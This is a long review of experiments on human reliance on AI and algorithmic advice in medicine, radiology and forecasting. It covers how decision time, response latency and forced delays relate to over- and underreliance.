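Doctors might do best to slow down only on the cases they are likely to get wrong, but they seem poor at spotting those cases. In Staal's 2021 experiment, residents' average confidence explained only 3% of the variation in their average accuracy. The residents wanted to look something up in 59% of the cases they got right and 68% of those they got wrong, but the difference wasn't significant.

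### When the suggestion is wrong

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024), in *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, gave 19 residents 12 written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis supposedly from a colleague. The suggestion was right in half the cases and wrong in the rest. It appeared on the same screen as the case, as concurrent advice, and an eye tracker recorded where the residents looked. The residents reached the right diagnosis in 57% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

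| | Final diagnosis right | Final diagnosis wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 69 s (64 cases) | 68 s (48 cases) |
| Wrong suggestion | 86 s (22 cases) | 71 s (88 cases) |

Residents spent significantly longer on cases with a wrong suggestion, but their times didn't differ significantly between right and wrong final diagnoses. Noticing that a suggestion doesn't fit can take time without leading to a diagnosis that does. For example, a resident may see that a patient's symptoms don't match appendicitis, spend another 20 seconds on the case, think of nothing better and say appendicitis anyway.

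The table gives only slight support for the idea that this happened often. Residents who ended up wrong after a wrong suggestion took two or three seconds longer than those with a right suggestion, and most of the delay was in the 22 cases that residents corrected. But an average could hide some failed attempts. If residents noticed a problem in a fifth of the 88 cases and spent 15 extra seconds on each, the average would rise by just three seconds. There were also too few corrections to show reliably whether the delay was confined to them.

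Eye tracking distinguished corrected from uncorrected suggestions more clearly than total time did. Residents looked at the details that pointed to the right diagnosis for 6.3 seconds when they corrected a wrong suggestion, and for 3.9 seconds when they did not. That 2.4-second difference is a small part of the 15-second difference in total time, so someone could read the whole case slowly without dwelling on those details.

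Staal and colleagues think that residents who already knew the disease knew which details to look for, and that this is a more likely explanation for the correction than the extra time spent looking at the right lines. If so, forcing the others to spend 86 seconds on the case wouldn't have helped them much.

In the 48 cases in the upper right cell, residents rejected a right suggestion in about the same time as others took to accept one. Overruling advice can be as quick as following it, and in these cases it was underreliance. Confidence didn't distinguish the groups either. Residents who were wrong after a wrong suggestion were 67% confident on average, the same as those who were right after a right one.

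People can look at all the information they need and still follow wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies that describe this as "looking but not seeing". In their own experiment, 120 medical students prescribed from lists of medicines with help from a simulated alert system. When the system wrongly warned against a safe medicine, students left it out in 64% of scenarios, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. The instructions had told them to double-check alerts against a drug reference that was always available, but spending time on it wouldn't guarantee that they took in the information.

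### Agreeing with a model and overruling it

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, timed 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals as they decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. A model recommended admission or discharge for each of ten invented patients. Participants saw the recommendation and a severity score for every patient, and for the last five they also saw charts explaining the score.

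| | Agreed with the model | Disagreed with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 48 s | 61 s |
| Score and explanation | 38 s | 84 s |

When clinicians were shown explanations, a decision against the model took longer than a decision in its favour about 75% of the time. Without explanations, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Wysocki and colleagues interpret the quick agreements as over-reliance on the explanations, and the slow disagreements as a sign that the explanations made people reflect.

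But the slow disagreements weren't necessarily correct. The model was designed to be wrong about two patients, recommending that they be sent home because it accounted only for the severity of COVID-19 and not for complications of their chemotherapy. Participants correctly overruled it 20 times on those two. On the other eight patients, they made the right decision about 87% or 88% of the time, so they wrongly overruled the model roughly 23 times. About half of the slow disagreements were therefore correct, compared with about 86% of the quicker agreements.

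Participants agreed faster when the advice came with an explanation, but this also didn't coincide with more overreliance. Fifteen participants accepted wrong advice about one patient when it came without an explanation, and eleven accepted wrong advice about a different patient when it came with one. The explanation may not have caused the drop, since the patients differed, but the faster agreement would have suggested a rise.

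Everyone saw the patients in the same order, so practice or boredom could also have made the later agreements faster. The researchers acknowledge they can't rule out either. Nine participants spent less than six minutes on the ten patients, an average of under 36 seconds per patient, which suggests that some were in a hurry to finish.

### Reading scans with AI

Studies of AI in radiology often report how long radiologists take to read a scan, because radiologists want to save time. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI wrongly marked a spot as an aneurysm. The last two columns of the table show how often radiologists were certain that such a spot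 was not an aneurysm.

| Experience | Time without AI | Time with AI | Certain, without AI | Certain, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 228 s | 164 s | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 157 s | 126 s | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 154 s | 118 s | 63% | 63% |

All three groups saved time, but the false alarms clearly swayed only the inexperienced radiologists. The most experienced group read 23% faster with AI and was as sure as before that the false alarms were harmless. The moderately experienced group saved the least time, 19%, and became somewhat less sure, though not significantly. These comparisons are rough because each group had only three radiologists, but they are evidence against using saved time as a measure of overreliance.

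A radiologist could follow a false alarm without believing it. Two radiologists told the researchers they would feel obliged to order a follow-up for legal reasons even when they doubted the finding. Such a doctor might check carefully, conclude that the AI is wrong and act on its advice anyway.

Kim and colleagues break the times down by experience but not by whether the AI was right, so the average saving of 43 seconds has more than one possible explanation. The radiologists might have saved 43 seconds on every scan, with or without a false alarm. The average would be the same if they saved 87 seconds on scans without false alarms and none on the rest because they stopped to examine the dubious spots, which would be a sign of checking.

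The researchers also selected scans for false alarms, not for aneurysms the AI had missed. Many of the radiologists assumed the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and weren't worried about missed aneurysms. A radiologist who trusts the AI to find everything could save a lot of time by searching less, and the harm would show only on scans where the AI had missed something.

AI doesn't always save time. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), a junior radiologist's median time rose from 107 to 122 seconds with AI, and a senior radiologist's from 89 to 103. Both radiologists in *Human-AI Interaction With AI-Assisted Tumor Overlays in Pediatric Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2026) were also slower with AI. The order of work may matter. Kim's radiologists were told to look at the AI's marks before the original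 images, which could shorten the search, whereas consulting the marks after a full search can only add to the work.

The reporting task can affect radiologists' times more than AI does. In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* (2026), six radiologists looked for liver lesions. When they had to report every lesion, AI cut their median time from 38 seconds to 30. When they had to report only suspected metastases, they took 18 seconds without AI and 17 with it. Although AI saved almost no time on the second task, the radiologists found more metastases with it (66.8%, up from 62.5%) and raised no more false alarms.

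In the breast ultrasound study, AI halved the median time from 6 seconds to 3 without a significant change in diagnostic accuracy. Most of the reduction in the mean, from 28 seconds to 9.5, must have come from the longest readings. One experienced reader took 40 seconds or more on a quarter of cases without AI, but 4 seconds or less on three-quarters of cases with it. The long readings may have included careful second looks at doubtful cases, or they may have been interruptions, and it's impossible to tell from the times which of these disappeared with AI.

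AI can prevent some errors while causing others, so clinicians may make new errors even when their overall accuracy is unchanged. In Kim's study, inexperienced radiologists found 69% of aneurysms without AI and all of them with it, but the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. That drop could be due to chance, but an overall accuracy score would have combined it with the improvement in detection.

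Clinicians can also work faster with automated advice without accepting all of it. In *Development and evaluation of a deep incremental learning system for mammography* (2026), four radiologists worked 19.5% faster with a model that was right 90% of the time. Their average accuracy with its help was only 80%, up from 77% alone, and one of them got worse. They would have scored higher by copying the model, so they evidently didn't accept everything it recommended.

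Some studies divide reading times by type of scan. In the Singapore study, AI saved 18 seconds on mammograms without cancer and 11 seconds on those with it. This doesn't show how long radiologists spent when the AI misled them, because it could be right or wrong about either kind of mammogram. The smaller saving might mean that they kept looking carefully at the mammograms with cancer.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) reports the largest differences, from routine breast screening in Germany. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it left unclassified and 99 seconds on those that triggered its "safety net" for suspicious findings. Radiologists may have looked less closely because of the tag. But images that an AI can confidently call normal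 are probably easier for people too, so radiologists might have read them just as quickly without the tag. The researchers couldn't time the radiologists who worked without AI, so there is no baseline for the 16 seconds.

They calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, which made up 56.7% of the total. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Quick readings of those examinations therefore probably missed few of the cancers that screening can find. A cancer that both the AI and a hurried radiologist missed wouldn't appear in the detection rate, and would be discovered only through symptoms or a later examination.

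## Timing studies in forecasting

In the clinical studies, the researchers knew the right diagnosis when a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, but nobody knows the right answer to a forecasting question until later. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked people about events that hadn't happened yet, so neither the participants nor the AI could look up the outcome. A forecaster can check the figures and reasoning behind an AI's forecast but can't yet compare the forecast with the outcome, so it is hard to say how long a proper check would take, or whether a quick acceptance left time for one.

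The outcome of a single forecast is also weak evidence of whether a forecaster relies too much on advice. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates, an AI estimates 80%, and she adopts the AI's figure. If the bank leaves rates alone, she may still have been right to follow the advice, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. It takes many forecasts to show whether someone is overreliant. She could also have chosen 70%, which would neither fully accept nor fully reject the advice.

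### How far a forecast moves

Researchers usually measure this partial movement with the weight of advice, the measure from the pathology study:

weight of advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) ÷ (advice − initial forecast)

The table shows some invented forecasts of how many boxes of a product a shop will sell.

| Initial forecast | AI's forecast | Final forecast | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
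| 100 | 140 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 140 | 110 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 140 | 140 | 1 |
| 100 | 140 | 90 | −0.25 |
| 100 | 102 | 105 | 2.5 |

In the fourth row, the person moved away from the advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which had people predict apartment prices, ignores the direction of the change, so it would score that row the same as the second. In the last row, a change of five boxes produces a very large weight because the person and the AI nearly agreed at first.

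*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) leaves out gaps of less than five units and limits the weight to between 0 and 1. Under these rules, the average weight for advice from a personal AI was 0.41, compared with a pooled estimate of 0.55. The margin of error on the pooled estimate runs from 0.36 to 0.70, so the two may not differ. Weights from studies with different rules are also hard to compare.

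An average weight of 0.5 on advice could mean that everyone moved halfway toward it, or that half the people copied it and the rest ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore separates whether people changed their answers from how far they moved. The source of the advice, AI or human, affected how often people changed their answers, but those who changed them behaved similarly with either source.

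### Time and accuracy in forecasting tournaments

The best-known evidence on time and accuracy comes from people forecasting without an automated aid. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Over two years, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date.

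Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast probabilities and what happened. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.08, if it happens, and 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28, if it doesn't. Because people chose which questions to answer, the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

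Forecasters who spent longer viewing questions before answering were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.30 between viewing time and Brier score (lower is better). After the researchers adjusted for intelligence, knowledge, training, teamwork and other habits, the coefficient shrank to −0.13. How often people updated their forecasts was a much stronger predictor of accuracy, with a coefficient of −0.45 in the same analysis. Someone who returns to a question ten times for 20 seconds may do better than someone who studies it once for several minutes, but would look hasty in a log that times each visit separately.

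It is unclear how long these people took. The paper gives the average viewing time as 3.60 minutes in the text but 3.6 seconds in a table, and 3.6 seconds is too short to read most of the questions. The researchers took logarithms of the times, so 3.6 may be an average logarithm. If it is the natural logarithm of a time in seconds, the typical time was about 37 seconds.

The correlation could mean that extra time improves forecasts, or that motivated forecasters both take longer and do other things that make them accurate. Ability doesn't seem to explain the link, because viewing time was almost unrelated to scores on the tests of intelligence and political knowledge. Motivation is more plausible, because people who spent longer on a reasoning test before the tournament also tended to forecast slightly better (a correlation of −0.12). They couldn't have learned anything about forecasting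 topics such as North Korea from the test's abstract patterns, so the extra time probably reflects a habit of making an effort.

The researchers randomly assigned some people to teams, and team members spent longer on questions and were more accurate. In one analysis, viewing time accounted for about a quarter of the teams' advantage, which is weak evidence that the extra time helped. But team members also shared articles, argued about the evidence and may not have wanted to let each other down. Any of these could have made them both slower and more accurate, so the experiment shows that teamwork improved accuracy but not that the extra time did.

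*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, a later tournament study, finds that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate and that intelligence consistently predicts accuracy. It also accounts for how long before the outcome people made their forecasts. This is different from how many seconds they spent on the page, and it matters because a forecast made the day before an election can draw on far more information than one made six months earlier.

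*Judgmental forecasting* (Moritz, Siemsen and colleagues, 2014) studied people predicting the next values in a series, as a shop does with its sales, and found larger errors in both very fast and very slow decisions. An article from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School attributes the slow errors to overthinking, though people may also be slow because they are confused. The researchers report that changing people's decision speed can improve their forecasts, which is better evidence that time itself matters than anything in the tournament. If both extremes are harmful, making everyone slow down could help hasty forecasters but not slow ones.

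### Timing people as they adjust an AI forecast

Very few studies time people as they accept or adjust a statistical or AI forecast. Studies of language models have mostly tested whether the help makes forecasts more accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant available throughout. People with either of two stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. None of the study's four hypotheses concerns decision time.

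The researchers told one of the stronger assistants to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events usually happen). People who used it still did better than the comparison group, which had no forecast to consult. So even if the researchers had timed everyone, quick acceptance of this assistant's advice would have been hard to classify as overreliance.

The closest timing evidence comes from *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. How long participants took to give their first answer didn't predict whether they would revise it. After the advice appeared, those who took longer were more likely to change their answer and changed it by more. The paper warns against concluding that the extra time caused the changes, since deciding where to move a slider itself takes time.

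A slider that starts at the person's own forecast reverses the usual suspicion that fast decisions come from copying the advice. Ignoring the advice is fastest because the slider is already in place, while copying it exactly requires dragging the slider all the way there. Copying can be fastest when the interface has an "accept" button. One remedy would be to make everyone type a final number, so that keeping a forecast takes about as much work as changing it.

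Some people in the experiment who were already certain of an answer left the slider alone after seeing that the AI agreed. They spent a median of 2 seconds after the advice appeared, which the paper presents as a sign that they weren't keeping their answers merely to avoid moving the slider. But it also takes about two seconds to see a number and press a button, so this is weak evidence that they thought about the advice, which they had little reason to do, as in the student task.

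Quickly dismissing a forecast may also be a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people generally followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. If such a professional glances at the AI's figure and keeps her own, an observer may mistake her underreliance for expertise because she decided quickly.

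### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

The time an aid takes to produce a forecast can also affect whether people use it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants. In most of them, people imagined a job such as forecasting sales and read that a colleague or an algorithm had produced a prediction, with response times described in phrases such as "immediately" or "after a long pause". They didn't wait for the prediction themselves.

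In the first two studies, people rated slow predictions from a colleague as more accurate than fast ones, but slow predictions from an algorithm as less accurate. The third study, with 486 participants, found the same pattern on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Source of the prediction | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Speed strongly affected how people judged a colleague but only slightly affected how they judged an algorithm. Efendić and colleagues explain this through effort and difficulty. Participants thought that slower predictions had taken more effort, whether they came from a colleague or an algorithm. But 81% thought predicting sales was difficult for a human, while 79% thought it was easy for an algorithm. People find effort reassuring when a task is hard, so the slow colleague seemed more accurate.

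For algorithms, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that it therefore can't explain why people rated slow algorithms lower. They suggest that slowness might make people suspect a bug.

The fourth study varied the difficulty directly, in two versions with 100 people each. Participants learned that a prediction was easy because nine or ten pieces of information were available, or very difficult because only one or two were. When the prediction was difficult, they rated slow predictions as more accurate than fast ones. When it was easy, they rated slow predictions as less accurate in one version and about the same in the other. The overall penalty for slow algorithms wasn't statistically significant in either version.

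The effect seems to grow with experience. In the fifth study, 236 people rated an algorithm's predictions for 12 football matches, and each person read about either fast predictions or slow ones. People rated the slow predictions 0.44 points lower than the fast ones on the first match and 0.78 points lower on the last.

In a sixth study, people were more inclined to consult a colleague instead of the algorithm when the algorithm was slow. They were about as inclined to do so after a fast prediction as when they had no information about its speed, so slowness seems to put people off more than speed attracts them.

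In the last study, 200 people chose three football predictions and earned five pence for each one that came true. The fast predictions had supposedly taken about 1 to 3 seconds and the slow ones about 11 to 13. People picked fast predictions 63.5% of the time, and the preference was stronger among Americans, who knew less about the English league.

The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who averaged more than ten seconds per match, in case those people were looking up the teams. They dropped the rule because it would have removed 98 people. This illustrates the risk of setting a cutoff for suspicious decision times before seeing how long people normally take.

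### A slow chatbot

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied how long people waited for a chatbot's answers. The researchers, most of them at New York University, recruited 240 adults in the United States online and had them use the chatbot for three writing or advice tasks, such as composing a slogan or commenting on a job offer. Answers began to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. The same model wrote all the answers.

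| Rating out of 7 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People also rated answers as more useful after a 9-second delay than after a 2-second one (6.44 versus 6.19), but the 20-second group didn't differ reliably from either. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* says people viewed slower answers more favourably, but that was true of only two of the seven ratings. Trust didn't change significantly, and people sent about as many prompts and copied text about as often whatever the delay.

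Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 14% worried about a technical problem. This worry was most common after long waits and in the advice tasks. It resembles the suspicion of a bug that Efendić and colleagues proposed.

### Why the results differ

Changing expectations may have strengthened the difference, but they can't have created it. In 2020, people may have expected an algorithm to work like a calculator, and by 2026 they had used chatbots that pause to reason. But *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion* (Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues, 2023) had already found that 116 students were less averse to an AI's advice when it responded slowly, and it cites a 2019 paper by Park and colleagues, *A slow algorithm improves users' assessments of the algorithm's accuracy*.

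Task difficulty is a better explanation. Commenting on a friend's career change probably seems harder for a machine than forecasting sales, and Efendić and colleagues found that when a question is hard, people prefer slow answers, even from an algorithm. But Tan and colleagues didn't ask how difficult the tasks seemed. Lebedeva and colleagues found the benefit of slowness both in tasks that call for quick thinking and in tasks that call for slow thinking, which doesn't fit this explanation well if people regard the quick-thinking tasks as easy.

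How people learned about the delay may also matter. Most of Efendić's participants compared fast and slow predictions and were told the speed each time, whereas Tan's participants experienced only one speed, and just 27% of the two-second group noticed any delay. A phrase like "after an extensive delay" may itself lead people to think that something has gone wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, since the football studies found a penalty even when people saw only one speed, or saw the speed in seconds.

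The two sets of results also conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. An answer can seem more thoughtful without seeming more likely to be true, and Tan's participants didn't trust the slower chatbot more. To find out whether the task or the type of AI matters, researchers could attribute identical forecasts to either a statistical program or a chatbot, make people wait for them, and vary how hard the question appears.

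Timing participants' decisions in such an experiment would also be useful. If a slow answer seems carefully considered, participants may accept it sooner because they see less need to check it. They may also accept it sooner because they used the wait to think, and timing that starts when the answer appears would not include that thinking. Five of Tan's participants, all in the nine-second groups, described using the wait productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

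## Experiments that make people wait

Researchers can measure the effect of extra time by assigning some people to wait, just as they can measure the effect of haste by assigning some to hurry. In a forced delay, people can't see the advice, or can't submit a decision, until a set time has passed. The experiments below test whether people who have to wait make better use of advice. The studies of slow algorithms and chatbots in the forecasting section also made people wait, or imagine waiting, but they mostly measured what people thought of a slow aid.

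The delay can come before the advice appears or after it. Suppose software checks invoices for a clerk. If its verdict appears ten seconds after the invoice, she can look at the figures first and may notice a wrong total before she reads that the invoice is fine. If the verdict appears at once but the "confirm" button stays disabled for ten seconds, she knows the recommendation while she waits, and could use the time to look for reasons either to reject it or to agree with it.

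### Waiting before the advice appears

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports online and in-person studies that varied how quickly an algorithm gave people advice on simple visual judgments. When the algorithm responded slowly, people followed a good algorithm more and a bad one somewhat less.

Park's participants apparently became better at telling good algorithms from bad ones. If slowness had only changed how much they trusted algorithms, they would probably have followed both kinds more or both kinds less. Efendić and colleagues, for instance, found that slow algorithms seemed less accurate, which should reduce reliance on good and bad ones alike. In *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, a master's thesis on the same studies, Park (2020) reports that interviewees often spent the wait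 thinking about the task and comparing the algorithm's way of estimating with their own. Someone who already has an estimate when the advice arrives can see how far apart the two are, and after a few tasks will have some idea whether the algorithm is any good. But people may overstate how usefully they spent a wait when a researcher asks about it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions, including a wait. These features act at the moment of decision and are meant to make people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

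The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals online. For each meal, they picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then picked a replacement with few carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions for both. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained little. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

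- **Wait:** the message "AI is processing the image" appeared for 30 seconds before the suggestion.
- **On demand:** people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** people answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

Two simpler designs showed the suggestion immediately, and people in a further condition had no AI. The table gives the results for the first choice, the source of carbohydrates.

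| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With ten ingredients to choose from, 8% is about what people would score by guessing. The forcing designs raised the score to 27%, which undid slightly less than half of the harm from wrong advice. The results were weaker for the whole replacement, which required both choices to be right. When the advice was wrong, correct answers rose from 3% to 9%, compared with 18% for people without an AI. The fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% could have been due to chance.

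These figures combine all three forcing designs, so they don't isolate the effect of waiting. The on-demand design didn't impose a wait, since people could click the button immediately. The designs didn't differ significantly, but each had only about 130 decisions on wrong advice, too few to detect a moderate difference. The 30-second wait could have produced most of the combined effect or very little of it.

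Later papers can make the experiment sound more specific than it was. None of the three designs asked people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, credits the improvement to making people do that.

The wait gave people time to think, but the message also made the AI look slow. A message such as "look at the meal first" would give people the same 30 seconds without making the AI look slow. The reported measures don't include decision time, so we don't know whether people accepted the suggestion more quickly after waiting.

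### Who benefits and who minds

People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less on average, but those differences could have been due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues instead emphasise that people who gave a system lower ratings for trust and preference tended to do better when its advice was wrong. They see this as a trade-off between how acceptable a design is and how well it works. But people gave these ratings after using the system, so those who caught its mistakes may have rated it lower because of them.

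The researchers also divided participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

| | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong advice: shown immediately | 77% | 50% |
| Accepted wrong advice: forcing designs | 57% | 37% |
| Correct despite wrong advice: shown immediately | 8% | 9% |
| Correct despite wrong advice: forcing designs | 29% | 26% |

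The researchers conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for this is weak for the choice of carbohydrate source, where correct answers rose by 21 points in one group and 17 in the other. The contrast was larger for the whole replacement, where the first group improved from 2% to 11% and the second from 3% to 6%. But the researchers tested each group separately, and finding a clear improvement in only one of them is weak evidence that the groups differ.

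Oddly, people who enjoy thinking accepted more wrong advice to begin with. People who enjoy it less were no better at finding the right ingredient, and more often chose one that was neither correct nor the AI's suggestion. A low rate of overreliance can therefore come from other mistakes.

Much shorter pauses may help too, even without any advice. *Pause before action* (2025) added a pause of 1 or 2.5 seconds before the possible answers appeared in a simple judgment task. Both pauses improved accuracy, but the longer one irritated people more. The paper suggests that a pause clears away the influence of the previous judgment and restores attention. If so, some of the benefit of delaying advice might come from a short rest between cases, not from forming an independent view. A 30-second delay may also be much longer than necessary, though assessing a plate of food takes longer than making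 a very simple judgment.

### Holding the advice back until people answer

People may not think about the task during a 30-second wait. Asking them to answer before they see the advice at least makes them commit to an answer, and the delay lasts only as long as they need. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested two versions of this idea. People judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

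In the first version, 80 people could press a key to see the AI's verdict. They did so on 27% of trials and followed the verdict more often than when it appeared automatically. This suggests that they asked when they were undecided and then took the answer. Across all trials where the AI was right, they did slightly worse than with automatic advice, because they made many mistakes without asking for help. Their total scores didn't differ significantly between the two procedures.

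In another experiment, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. The table shows the results as percentages of all decisions.

| | Advice shown with the faces | Advice shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so saw no advice | n/a | 1.9% |
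| Correct in the end | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The difference in final accuracy could have been due to chance. The researchers' conclusion that withholding advice increases underreliance is right for the advice people actually saw, although the table seems to contradict it. After a disagreement, people whose advice was initially withheld accepted correct advice only about 59% of the time, whereas people who saw correct advice with the faces agreed with it 94% of the time.

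But the 59% leaves out the many cases in which the person's first answer was right. Across all decisions, people who answered first were less likely to end up disagreeing with the AI when it was correct (4.0% compared with 5.6%). They were also more likely to end up with the same wrong answer as the AI (2.8% compared with 2.1%), although most of those people never saw its answer and so can't have relied on it. As with the 20 wrong recommendations in the first section, the apparent effect depends on which cases the researchers include in the denominator.

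Another drawback of showing advice only after a disagreement is that nothing prompts a second look when the person and the AI make the same mistake. The log no longer contains the quick confirmations that would look suspicious, even though some of those decisions are still wrong.

### Waiting after the advice appears

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed people the advice immediately and controlled how long they had to consider it. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass or fail a class, and showed them an AI's prediction alongside ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly hours of study. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, and gave them 15 practice cases on which this was true.

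The 36 test cases came in four blocks, which allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. Each person got these times in a random order, and nobody could go on to the next case until the time ran out. In eight cases, the AI had made a correct prediction but the researchers showed people the opposite. People disagreed with this altered advice 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the advice about 10% of the time however long they had.

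This combination is promising because if extra time simply made people more contrary, they would have rejected more of the unaltered advice as well. The size of the effect is uncertain, though. The fitted increase was about one percentage point per second, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 1.8.

It is also unclear how much of the increase came from waiting. Each time slot was both a minimum and a maximum, so the 10-second slot hurried people and the 25-second slot made them wait. After a trial run, the researchers had chosen slots that ranged from a necessary amount of time to a sufficient one. Part of the 19-point difference may therefore come from the harm of time pressure, which Swaroop's countdown also produced. Measuring the effect of a forced wait would require another group that saw the same advice and could move on at will. Only 15 of the 47 people said they frequently used all the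 time they had.

The altered advice may also have been unusually easy to catch. The AI's displayed predictions were wrong in 15 of the 36 cases. The researchers had planted eight of these errors, and the other seven were the model's own, among the 28 unaltered cases. A person who disagreed with the AI in 10% of those 28 cases disagreed about three times. Even if every one of those disagreements was with an actual error, people caught fewer than half of the model's own errors, and more time made no visible difference.

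The two kinds of error might differ because of what the record shows. In the eight altered cases, the model had predicted correctly from the record, so the record probably contradicted the advice that people saw. The model's own errors tend to occur when the record is misleading. For example, if a student with no absences and good study habits fails anyway, someone who looks at the record for another 15 seconds may only become surer that the student will pass.

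*Adjust for Trust* tested delays before and after an AI's recommendation. When people reported low trust in the AI, they saw the message "AI is thinking..." for 10 seconds before its recommendation. When they reported high trust, they saw the recommendation and then had to wait 10 seconds before making a final decision. The delay before the recommendation didn't reduce underreliance, but the delay after it reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate.

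The researchers used the two delays at different levels of trust to correct different errors, so the results don't show that a delay works better after advice than before it. Someone who distrusts an AI may also need evidence that it is right more than they need time to think. But the second result is useful evidence about who should wait. Someone who trusts the AI a lot is more likely to have accepted its advice without checking it, and a pause gives them a chance to check. Making everyone pause would also delay people who were already sceptical, and might lead them to reject more correct advice.

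### When a delay is worth having

A delay can reduce overreliance and still leave people with no more correct answers than before. Rastogi and colleagues give a formula that shows why. For a decision with two options,

accuracy = q × R + (1 − q) × (1 − W)

where q is the share of advice that is right, R the share of right advice that people accept, and W the share of wrong advice that they accept. The first part counts right recommendations that people accept, and the second counts wrong ones that they reject.

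Suppose that an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases. Without a delay, people accept 95% of its right advice and 50% of its wrong advice, so they make 90.5 correct decisions on average (85.5 + 5). A delay lowers acceptance of wrong advice to 30%, which adds two correct decisions. If it also lowers acceptance of right advice to 92%, people make 2.7 fewer correct decisions in those cases. Overall accuracy then falls to 89.8%, even though the delay reduces overreliance by two-fifths.

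In general, a delay that lowers both rates improves accuracy only if

(1 − q) × fall in W > q × fall in R

The more accurate the aid, the more selective the effect has to be.

| Accuracy of the aid | Fall in W needed to offset each one-point fall in R |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 60% | 1.5 points |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 90% | 9 points |
| 95% | 19 points |

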